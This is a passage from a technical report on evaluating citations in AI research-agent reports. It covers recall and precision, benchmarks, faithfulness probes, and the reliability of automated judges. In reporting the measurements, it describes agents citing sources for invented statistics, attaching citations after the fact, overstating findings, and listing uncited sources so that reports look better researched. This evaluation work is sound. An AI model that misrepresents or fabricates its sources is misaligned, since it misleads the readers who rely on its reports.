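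Some claims need several sources. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence on cycling that cites one page for better cardiovascular health and another for lower cholesterol. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do. The software should therefore split the sentence or show the judge both pages at once. *CompareDR* allows joint support but tells the judge not to supply missing premises. If one source shows that a drug lowers blood pressure and another shows that people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes, the two together don't establish that the drug prevents strokes.

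### Citation recall and precision

Two measures summarize the verdicts for a whole report:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements that need a citation

citation precision = citations that help to support their statement / all citations

Liu and colleagues defined citation recall and citation precision for human graders in April 2023. A month later, Gao and colleagues automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE. In ALCE, a statement counts towards recall if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, support it. A citation counts towards precision if its statement passes on recall and either the citation supports the statement alone or the other citations don't support it.

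Suppose a report has five sentences that need citations:

| Sentence | Sources cited | What the sources support | Counts towards recall | Citations that count towards precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A supports all of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | B, C | Each supports half | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | D, E | D supports all of it, E none | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | F | F supports none of it | No | 0 of 1 |
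| 5 | None | Nothing to check | No | None |

Recall is 3/5 (60%) and precision is 4/6 (67%). If the judge instead compares each sentence with one source at a time and requires full support, B and C both fail, and the same report passes on only two of the six pairs (33%).

ALCE checked citations with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to decide whether one text entails another. Developers now usually prompt a general language model instead, as Hirsch and colleagues did. Recall still means roughly what it did originally, but papers now define precision in different ways. *DEEPRUBRIC* accepts a citation even if it supports only some of the statement's key points. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, precision is the share of cited papers that appear in a human author's reference list, which doesn't test whether those papers support the statements citing them. Precision figures from different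 papers are therefore often not comparable.

Even recall scores need interpretation. Liu and colleagues found an average of 51.5% for AI search engines in early 2023. In the 2026 tests by Hirsch and colleagues, AI-Q scored 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. MS-Agent's low score mostly reflects faulty footnotes, since only about 11% of the errors in its final reports were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit's main problem was more serious, because it often cited sources for statistics it had invented.

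An answer can have a high citation score and still be poor. Gao and colleagues show that a system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so they score fluency and correctness separately. Liu and colleagues found that responses people considered more helpful tended to have less precise citations, perhaps because systems that copy closely from their sources cite accurately but include irrelevant text.

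### The PwC benchmark

The most detailed comparison of models on this task comes from Onweller and colleagues, who work at the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). In May 2026, they reported tests of 14 models on research questions from a set of 130. Each model searched the web and wrote a cited report. The evaluation then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant to the claim, and whether the page supported the claim's facts. These are the results for eight of the models:

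| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

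Links cited by each of the 11 proprietary models worked at least 94% of the time and led to relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but the pages supported the claims only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. The three open models produced a cited report only 17% to 40% of the time.

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. The share of citations that supported their claims fell as the limit rose:

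| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that a model with more sources is more likely to confuse them. This is plausible, but a model that has searched more may instead be making more specific claims, which are harder to support. It may also be combining more sources in one sentence. The evaluation scores each claim against each source separately, so a sentence that needs two sources can fail against both.

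It is also unclear how much of each page the judge received. For the relevance check, the software cut the source to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The paper states no limit for the support check, although its pseudocode passes the same fetched text to both. Leung and colleagues, from the same PwC team, print the full support prompt, which mentions no limit either. If the cut applied to both checks, it could explain part of the gap between them, because the start of a page usually shows its topic but may not contain the cited fact.

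The judge's errors add further doubt. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, but don't report its false pass or false fail rate. When the PwC team later tested eight judges on deliberately difficult material, the judges wrongly failed 18% to 47% of the citations that supported their claims.

The samples also look small. Every success rate in the paper is a multiple of one-thirtieth, and some, such as 83.3%, are impossible with 130 questions, so each model may have answered only about 30. The paper gives no sample sizes for the search-depth test, where GPT-5.4's 78.6% could come from as few as 14 citations. The results of that test also don't match the main test well. In the main test, the proprietary models made 73 to 211 tool calls and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, but in the search-depth test it scored only 17% to 37% with limits of 70 or more calls.

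Liu and colleagues and Hirsch and colleagues also found many unsupported sentences using different methods, so the broad finding still holds. But the true support rates are probably higher than 39% to 77%, because scoring one source at a time, any truncation of the source and an overly strict judge would all lower the scores. The evidence that more searching makes citations worse is suggestive, especially for GPT-5.4, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

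Figures for later systems measure different things. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports that the cited sources did not support one in nine claims. That rate is better than any model's in the PwC test, but a short search summary is an easier task than a research report. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Claude Opus 5 supplied an exact quotation for 98% of its clinical claims, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for all of its own. An exact quotation makes a claim easier to check, but it may not support the claim.

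### Whether the model used the source

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use "faithfulness" in a stricter sense in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also influenced the model when it wrote the statement. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany could arrive at the same answer and citation in two ways. It might read "The capital of Germany is Berlin" in a document and cite it, or it might already know the answer from training and then look for a document that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

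*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) points out that methods that compare texts test whether a source could support a claim, not whether it caused the claim. A probe of this kind receives the same claim and the same passage whether or not the model relied on the source. To test whether it did, researchers have to change what the model reads or examine its internal workings.

Wallat and colleagues took answers from Command R+, a model built to answer questions with citations, copied short phrases from them into other documents, and asked the same questions again. The model cited the altered document 57% of the time when it was a relevant document the model had not cited before, and 12% of the time when it was a random document.

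*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. Citations switched in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set of web questions.

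Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model cites the same document without the planted words, a control that Wallat and colleagues lacked. This control matters most for documents that the answer already cites for another sentence, for which Wallat and colleagues reported a rate of 55%. In Khan and Bhuyan's version, the model cited such documents somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, so the planted words did not raise the citation rate.

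These experiments are good evidence that matching words can determine where a citation goes, but they don't show that the answer came from the model's memory. Qwen may have read the Ledger article, used it and then attached the wrong citation number.

Van Dort and Heuss studied what makes Llama-3.1-8B add a citation. They ran the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, copied internal activations from one run to the other, and measured how the model's tendency to cite changed. Whether it cited depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. The study used a small model and one-fact questions, so large research agents may work differently.

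Asking the model which source it used is unreliable. In one test in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a model credited a passage in 65% of cases where the passage had not influenced its answer. Special training reduced this to 21–38%.

Another method is to remove the sources one at a time and see what changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes an answer whose citations were all correct. Removing one of the cited documents made little difference, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations. The method requires a new run for every document, and it counts a change in the citations as influence even if the answer stays the same.

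A reader who only wants to know whether a source backs a claim doesn't need to know whether the agent used the source to produce it. That matters more to someone predicting how the agent will behave when its sources change. An agent that recalls a drug's dose from memory and then finds a matching label will pass every check until the manufacturer changes the label. If the agent then repeats the old dose and cites the new label, a faithfulness probe can catch the contradiction.

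### When the source is wrong

A claim can be faithful to its source and still be false. If the blood pressure report contained a misprint and the true average fall was 3 mmHg, the silent claim would still pass, even with a better judge, because it matches the passage.

*CompareDR* handles this by asking for two verdicts: whether the originally cited source alone supports the claim, and whether all the available evidence does. A true claim with an irrelevant footnote therefore fails the first test but passes the second. The misprinted result passes the first but fails the second if another source gives the correct figure. NIST's faithfulness probe checks only the first, which suits its vetted documents, but a report built on open-web searches needs both.

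## Checking for omission and overreach

A claim can match its source and still mislead, because it leaves out something important or concludes more than the source can show. NIST has a separate probe for each fault. Its April slides divide the completeness probe into three checks:

- Intent: does the claim convey what the source meant?
- Certainty: is the claim only as confident as the source?
- Balance: does the claim keep the source's main trade-offs, or does it cherry-pick?

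The sufficiency probe checks whether the source is strong enough evidence to meet the claim's "burden of proof". It also checks scope, meaning whether the claim turns a finding from a narrow setting into a general one. Both checks concern what the source's evidence can show, whereas completeness concerns what the source says.

The three blood pressure claims come out as follows:

| Claim | Faithfulness | Completeness | Sufficiency |
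|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-number claim | Fail | Depends on the question | Fail, if the judge reads the rubric literally |
| Silent claim | Pass | Depends on the question | Pass |
| Long-term claim | Fail or partial | Fail | Fail |

The silent claim can pass on faithfulness and still fail on completeness. A claim can also be faithful but insufficient if the source itself overstates the evidence. Suppose a press release about the same 12-week trial states that the drug "is an effective long-term treatment for high blood pressure", and a report repeats the sentence and cites the press release. The claim passes on faithfulness because it matches the source. It also passes on completeness if the press release contains no qualifications, so only the sufficiency probe can catch the problem.

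### Whether the probes overlap

NIST calls the probes "mutually exclusive", which is reasonable if it means that each probe tests something different, but not if it means that a claim can fail only one of them.

The overlap follows partly from the definitions. If a source asserts only what its evidence shows, a claim that goes beyond the evidence also goes beyond what the source states or implies, so a strict faithfulness judge should fail it too. With careful sources, the sufficiency probe mainly catches claims that a lenient faithfulness judge passed. The probe matters more for press releases, opinion pieces and papers whose conclusions go beyond their data.

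Three hard cases show where the boundaries lie:

| Change | Main probe | Other probes that may fail it |
|---|---|---|
| "Suggest" becomes "prove" | Completeness (certainty) | Sufficiency, because proof needs stronger evidence; strict faithfulness |
| A finding in 84 adults with mild hypertension becomes a claim about all patients | Sufficiency (scope) | Completeness, because the claim drops "mild"; strict faithfulness |
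| The claim omits dizziness, and the question is only how far blood pressure fell | None | Completeness, if the judge doesn't know the question |

The change from "suggest" to "prove" belongs under completeness because a judge can check it by comparing the wording of the claim and the source. The claim about all patients belongs under sufficiency because the judge has to consider whether 84 people with a mild condition are representative of patients in general.

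The claim that omits the side effect should pass. However, NIST's short definition requires a claim to represent the source's "full message" and doesn't mention the reader's question. Almost every cited sentence would fail this test if it were applied literally, since a single sentence can't convey a paper's full message.

Overlap between the probes distorts any total score. Suppose two reports each have 60 cited claims, three probes check each claim, and the total score is the percentage of the 180 verdicts that are passes. In report A, six claims resemble the long-term claim and fail all three probes. In report B, 18 claims each omit one important limitation and fail only on completeness. Both reports have 18 failures and score 90%, but report A has six claims to correct and report B has 18.

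A better summary gives the share of claims with at least one failure (10% in report A and 30% in report B) next to the three separate rates. The audit trail can also record one main fault for each error and mark any other failures as secondary. If the word "long-term" causes three failures, the agent can then treat them as one error to fix.

### Four things called completeness

This report uses "completeness" only for the fair representation of a source, but evaluators also use the word for three other properties:

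| Property | What the evaluator asks | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair representation | Does the claim keep what matters in its source? | Compare each claim with the source it cites |
| Coverage | Does the report answer every part of the question? | Count the items on a rubric that the report meets |
| Use of the collection | Did the agent use every relevant document? | Divide the relevant documents used by all the relevant documents |
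| Citation presence | Does every claim that needs a citation have one? | Divide the cited claims by the claims that need a citation |

Citation presence is the easiest to measure. Four of the five sentences that needed citations in the earlier example had one, so citation presence was 80%. Citation recall was 60%, because one of those four sentences cited a source that didn't support it.

**Coverage.** The difficulty is deciding what a full answer should contain. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, leave this mostly to a language model. Their benchmark has 100 tasks, written by experts in 22 fields. For each task, the judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) writes its own criteria and weights under four headings, one of which is comprehensiveness. It then grades the agent's report alongside a reference report, because judges tended to give uniformly high scores to reports they read in isolation.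 The final score is

score = agent's points / (agent's points + reference's points)

A report as good as the reference gets 50%, and one with 60% of the reference's points gets 37.5%. Gemini's research agent had the highest comprehensiveness score, 48.5, followed by OpenAI's with 46.9.

That lead is hard to interpret, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge and an earlier run of Gemini's agent wrote the reference reports. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about circularity. In their benchmark, people wrote all 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks, and the best agents met less than 68% of those criteria on average.

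Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, also rely on experts. Their 100 tasks come from requests to the research agent of Perplexity, an AI search company, and 26 experts helped to write 3,934 criteria. An average task has 39 criteria, about nine of them on the breadth and depth of the analysis. A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and each has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault:

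score = sum of the weights of all met criteria / sum of the positive weights

The score can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose a rubric for the blood pressure question gives 10 points for stating the average fall and 6 for mentioning the dropouts, and takes away 20 for recommending long-term use. A report that states only the average fall scores 10/16, or 62.5%. If it also recommends long-term use, its total is -10, so it scores 0%.

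Perplexity's agent scored highest, at 70.5%, against 59.0% for Gemini's and 52.1% for OpenAI's. These results call for caution because Perplexity also built the benchmark. However, Zhong and colleagues sent tasks back for revision if Perplexity's agent scored above 90%, which works against their own system. The ranking also stayed the same with two other judges.

These totals measure more than coverage. About half of the criteria are facts that the report must state correctly, and an "unmet" verdict on one of them could mean that the report got the fact wrong or left it out. The totals also include presentation and citation quality.

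An expert needed 45 to 60 minutes, with a model's help, just to draft each DRACO rubric, which is too long for a live probe. The probe can instead use a model to split the user's question into parts before the agent starts, then check whether the finished report covers each part. The list of parts will be cruder than an expert's rubric because it can include only what is obvious from the question.

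Measuring how fully an agent used a collection requires knowing how many relevant documents it contains. Nobody knows that number for the open web, so an evaluator can show that an agent missed a particular study but can't show that it found every relevant one.

When the collection is fixed, people can check the documents the agent rejected. Suppose NIST's relevance check keeps 120 of 1,000 chunks, and all 120 are relevant. People then read a random sample of 100 of the 880 rejected chunks and find two relevant ones. This suggests that the agent wrongly rejected about 18 chunks in total and kept 87% of the relevant material. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 96%. Reading all 880 would give the exact figure, apart from disagreements about what counts as relevant. Finding out how many of the 120 chunks influenced the report requires a separate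 count.

It takes less work to look for contrary evidence only in the documents the agent retrieved. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a metric that compares every claim in an answer with every retrieved document to check whether the answer acknowledges conflicting evidence. This can catch a claim that cites the one favorable trial and ignores three unfavorable ones. But checking 60 claims against 20 documents takes 1,200 comparisons. Giving the judge all the documents at once is faster but often less accurate, because models merge or overlook contradictory details in long texts.

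An agent can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. In the tests by Du and colleagues, Gemini's agent was the most comprehensive, but the cited pages supported only 81% of its cited statements, compared with 90% for Perplexity's agent.

### How common the faults are

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine search engines and research agents in August 2025. Experts in various fields contributed 135 of the questions. The other 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. An answer to a debate question counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side. These are the results for the five research agents:

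| Research agent | One-sided answers | One-sided and highly confident answers | Listed sources never cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 0% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 19.6% | 66.3% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0% | 32.6% |

A single contrary statement is enough to pass this test, so the failure rates are striking. However, many of the questions invite a one-sided answer. One is why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and an answer that lists only obstacles does what the user asked. Perhaps it should also challenge the premise, but failing to do so isn't quite the same fault as cherry-picking from a source.

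Copilot's answers were nearly always one-sided, but none of the one-sided answers had the highest confidence rating. NIST's completeness probe combines two faults, lack of balance and excess certainty. It should report them separately, because a single completeness score would hide the difference.

Sources that an agent lists but never cites are weaker evidence of omission, since they may have contained nothing useful. But they make a report look better researched than it is.

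The judge's decisions on whether a source supported a statement correlated only moderately with human labels (0.62 on 100 examples). Some of the resulting figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Perplexity's agent gave about six citations per answer, 58% of them accurate, yet Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that 97.5% of its relevant statements were not supported by any listed source.

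Evidence of overreach comes from Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten language models, and looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a result:

- It drops the numbers or the particular group studied, so that a finding about some patients becomes a statement about patients in general.
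- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "reduced" becomes "reduces".
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

They also tested whether it helps to tell the model not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how often a summary of a medical abstract made a broader kind of statement that was absent from the original, for four of the newer models:

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
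|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

For most models, asking for accuracy made the problem worse. On 100 medical articles, the odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were almost five times as high for language models as for experts writing in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

One example resembles the long-term claim. A trial concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, was better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary omits the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it adds safety, which the conclusion doesn't mention. Each of NIST's three probes could justifiably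 fail it.

But many of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are harmless. They classified summaries by grammar and did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader statement. In one of their examples, "was associated with" became "is associated with" in a sentence that still named the same group of patients. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how many summaries would mislead readers.

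Whether a sentence overreaches also depends on who reads it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently. A judge may therefore pass a sentence that readers will interpret more broadly than the judge did.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) provides the most relevant recent evidence. They tested seven research systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on questions from four benchmarks. They compared each of a report's main conclusions with all the documents the report cited, rather than checking each claim against one source. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole is weaker or more mixed.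 For example, one report included the claim that a training method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to the evidence, the method only reduces.

The judge scored each conclusion from 1 (fair) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), with 3 meaning an important qualification was missing. On the largest set of questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more ranged from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

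Those shares are probably too high for some systems. Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions by hand. When the judge gave a score of 3 or more, one of them agreed only 62% of the time, although the two researchers often disagreed with each other too. The judge also exaggerated the difference between systems, scoring Gemini 1.33 points above GPT-5.6 Luna on average, compared with 0.75 points for the same researcher. Both scored Gemini higher, so the evidence that systems differ is stronger than the evidence on how much.

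Part of the cause is that agents often don't read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, and otherwise they relied on search results. A short search snippet may contain a paper's headline finding and none of its limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues had both models rewrite their reports with the full documents, with instructions to match their conclusions to the evidence, or with both:

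| Conclusions that scored 3 or more | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

An agent that has never seen a limitation can't report it, however careful its instructions.

### Why omission is harder to judge than contradiction

A judge can find a contradiction by comparing two pieces of text, such as "16 mmHg" in the claim and "6 mmHg" in the source. An omission leaves no text in the claim to compare with the source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, suggest that this is why judges find omissions in clinical notes much less reliably than added or altered facts. *AbsenceBench* (2025) supports this explanation, since language models did poorly when asked to identify text missing from a document but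 improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap. A completeness probe can't use placeholders because the locations of the gaps aren't known in advance.

The judge also has to identify which omissions matter. A one-sentence claim leaves out nearly everything in a ten-page paper, and nearly all of those omissions are fine. Whether an omission matters depends on the reader's question, as with the dropouts in the blood pressure trial, so a judge that isn't given the question can't do this reliably.

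Judges disagree about importance even when they grade the same material. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same details in medical consultations, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.18. With a written rubric, it was 0.66. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the second used a different pair of models and many more details, but the improvement is large enough to suggest that much of the disagreement came from the lack of a shared definition of importance. Two clinicians who later used the rubric on 32 findings matched the existing grade 25 times and were never more than one grade away.

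### Wording that makes the decision checkable

"Is anything important missing?" is a poor instruction because it combines finding the qualifications, deciding which ones matter, and checking whether the claim includes them. Separating these steps gives the judge something definite to look for. Fox and colleagues found that listing the facts in a consultation and then checking the note for each one caught some of the omissions that had otherwise been missed.

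A completeness probe could do the same in two calls. In the first, the judge sees the source and the reader's question, but not the claim, so that the claim's framing can't influence the list:

> Copy word for word every statement in the source that limits, weakens or balances its findings. Consider who took part, how long the study lasted, what it compared, how certain the authors are, any harms, and any contrary results. Mark a statement as material if leaving it out could change the answer to the reader's question, and explain how.

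In the second call, the judge sees the list, the claim and the paragraph around it, since the next sentence may contain the qualification:

> For each material item, answer "stated", "implied" or "missing", and copy the words that state or imply it. If an item is missing, write the smallest change that would make the claim fair to the source.

For the question "Should people with mild hypertension take this drug?", the list would include the 12 weeks, the mild condition, the dropouts and the word "suggest". The claim that omits the dropouts does state the duration and the condition, and it doesn't overstate the authors' certainty, because it reports a measured fall instead of recommending the drug. The smallest repair is to add "although 9% of those taking it stopped because of dizziness". If the question were "How far did blood pressure fall in the trial?", the dropouts would not be material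 and the claim would pass.

Asking for the smallest repair also guards against overzealous judges, since anyone asked for a missing caveat can usually think of one. Singha Roy and colleagues tie each score to a repair:

| Score | Repair the claim needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | None, even if a further caveat would be possible |
| 2 | Add a caveat, but leave the conclusion as it is |
| 3 | Change the claim's scope, certainty or comparison |
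| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

A developer can then decide that a score of 2 produces a note and a score of 3 or more counts as a failure. The judge also has to take the claim's wording into account. A few patients whose blood pressure didn't fall would contradict "the drug always lowers blood pressure" but not "the drug can lower blood pressure."

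For sufficiency, the judge can compare the reach of the claim with the reach of the evidence:

> Write down the population, the period and the effect that the claim asserts. Next to each, copy the furthest-reaching evidence in the source. Fail the claim if any part goes beyond that evidence, and name the part. Judge certainty only if the source is as confident as the claim. Ignore omissions.

The last two instructions reduce double counting. The completeness probe covers claims that are more confident than their source. If the source is just as overconfident, as in the press release, the sufficiency probe has to cover the claim. For the long-term claim, the judge would check "high blood pressure" against 84 adults with mild hypertension, and "long-term" against 12 weeks.

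A person who disagrees with such a verdict can dispute a particular line, such as whether the dropouts are material, and software can confirm that the copied words appear in the source. The method still fails if the judge leaves a qualification off its list or never receives the part of the document that contains it. Studies often discuss their limitations many pages after the result, so the judge should make the list from the whole document where possible. One list per document is enough, because the reader's question stays the same. A report with 60 citations to 20 documents would need 20 calls to make the lists and 60 to check the claims.

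## How often automated judges miss errors, and which design choices help

One way to measure how often a judge catches errors is to plant a known error in sound work and see whether the judge's verdict changes. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this for research agents. In one, even the best judges noticed only about half of the errors, while in the other, judges rejected roughly 86% to 100% of the altered claims, depending on the kind of error. Much of the gap comes from differences in the judges' tasks.

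### Planting one error at a time

Researchers at Yale University and IBM built the first benchmark, REFLECT, which they describe in *Time to REFLECT* (2026). They started with records of research agents' work and with finished reports. For each test case, a language model rewrote one step of a record or one passage of a report to introduce one of 17 types of fault, and left the rest alone. This produced pairs of nearly identical texts:

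- 140 pairs have a reasoning fault. In one, an agent looking for dark matter results repeats a search it has already done instead of moving on to a second experiment.
- 132 pairs have a fault in the use of tools or their results, such as a search with a wrong date or a claim that cites the wrong source.
- 200 pairs have a fault in the report. One edit swaps two citation numbers, and another changes "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound.

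Two people with graduate-level training in language processing checked that each altered version had the intended fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit had introduced no other serious fault. They agreed with a kappa of 0.86. They saw the edit highlighted and the fault named, so their agreement shows that the faults are real, but not that someone reading the whole report unaided would notice them.

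Fourteen judges then scored both versions of each text separately. The table shows how often seven of them gave the original the higher score:

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.1% | 34.8% | 43.5% |
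| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The best scores were 45.7% on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on reports. With this many pairs, each score has a margin of error of seven to nine points, so the one-point gap between the top two judges on reports is too small to show which is better. The faults most relevant to a citation probe are wrong citations and unsourced claims, which make up 54 of the tool-use pairs. The best judge on those pairs, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 51.9%.

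A judge gets a pair right only if it scores the original strictly higher, so ties count as misses. A judge that picks whole numbers from 1 to 5 at random would therefore get 40% of pairs right, not 50%, because it would tie on a fifth of them. One that gives everything 4 out of 5 would get 0%. Qwen3-32B's zero on reasoning almost certainly reflects ties, since random scoring would have got dozens of the 140 pairs right.

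A score of 45.7% could therefore come from a judge that notices nearly half of the faults and gives both versions equal scores in the other pairs, or from one whose scores are worthless because it prefers the faulty version almost as often as the original. The published accuracies don't distinguish between these cases. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell when a chatbot uses a person's history appropriately, applies the same rule but reports ties separately. Its judges scored the better response higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, so they preferred the worse response in only about 1%. The task is different, but this is some reason to think that ties explain many of the misses in REFLECT too.

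A tie is often reasonable when a judge scores a whole report. Swapping two citation numbers hardly changes the quality of a long document, and a careful person might also give both versions 4 out of 5. These results are therefore not a general error rate for judges. They are strong evidence that a single quality score for a whole report won't reveal one bad citation, but much weaker evidence that a judge can't recognize a bad citation when asked about it directly.

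### Grading one citation at a time

Leung and colleagues tested this directly, using a report that covers 25 topics, from calculus to Antarctic penguins. They altered about 60% of its claims in 19 ways, for example by changing a number, reversing cause and effect, or citing a real page on the wrong topic. Eight judges decided whether each of 624 cited claims had a relevant source and whether the source supported the claim. The team compared each judge's 1,248 decisions with labels proposed by a panel of models and reviewed by a person.

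The main measure was F1, which combines both kinds of error in one number:

F1 = 2 × correct passes / (2 × correct passes + false passes + false fails)

A perfect judge scores 1. Costs in the table are relative to the cheapest judge:

| Judge | Cost | Relevance F1 | Support F1 | Support kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 | 0.701 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
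| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0.746 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.908 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2 | 0.823 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 | 0.590 |

The judges' 95% intervals for F1 on support all overlap, from 0.56–0.72 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.68–0.82 for Claude Opus 4.6. Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges are statistically indistinguishable on support. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because all eight judges graded the same claims, and comparing their grades claim by claim could reveal differences that the separate intervals don't show.

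The judges certainly make different kinds of mistakes. F1 adds false passes to false fails, so it can't show which kind a judge makes more often. The published F1 scores and false fail rates imply these approximate counts for two judges:

| | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Support F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Good citations failed, out of 115 | 21 | 54 |
| Bad citations passed, out of 509 | 71 | 12 |
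| False fail rate | 18% | 47% |
| False pass rate | 14% | 2% |

GPT-5.4 mini accepts about six times as many bad citations as GPT-OSS-120B, which rejects almost half of the good ones. Their F1 scores are close partly because only 18.4% of the claims in this deliberately adversarial report have real support. If the two judges had the same error rates on a more ordinary report, with 80 good citations and 20 bad ones, GPT-5.4 mini would fail about 15 good citations and pass 3 bad ones, for an F1 of 0.88. GPT-OSS-120B would fail about 38 good ones and pass at most one bad one, for an F1 of 0.69, and two-thirds of the citations it failed would be good.

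When errors are rare, most warnings can be false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can spot references to papers that don't exist. If 2% of references are fabricated, only 16.3% of the warnings from the best independent checker would be correct. Checking whether a paper supports a claim is a different task, but rare errors would lower the share of correct warnings there too.

The judges rejected about 86% of the most subtly altered claims, such as half-truths and understated numbers, and nearly all the claims that were changed to the opposite of the truth. They were more often too strict with good citations. Both findings come from a single report with planted errors, which may be easier to spot than the errors agents make on their own.

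The ranking also changed on harder cases. On decisions that had divided the labeling panel, GPT-5.4 mini's F1 for support rose to 0.780, the highest of the eight judges, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell to 0.672. A developer who compared only their full-set scores could pick the worse judge for borderline claims.

### Newer judges

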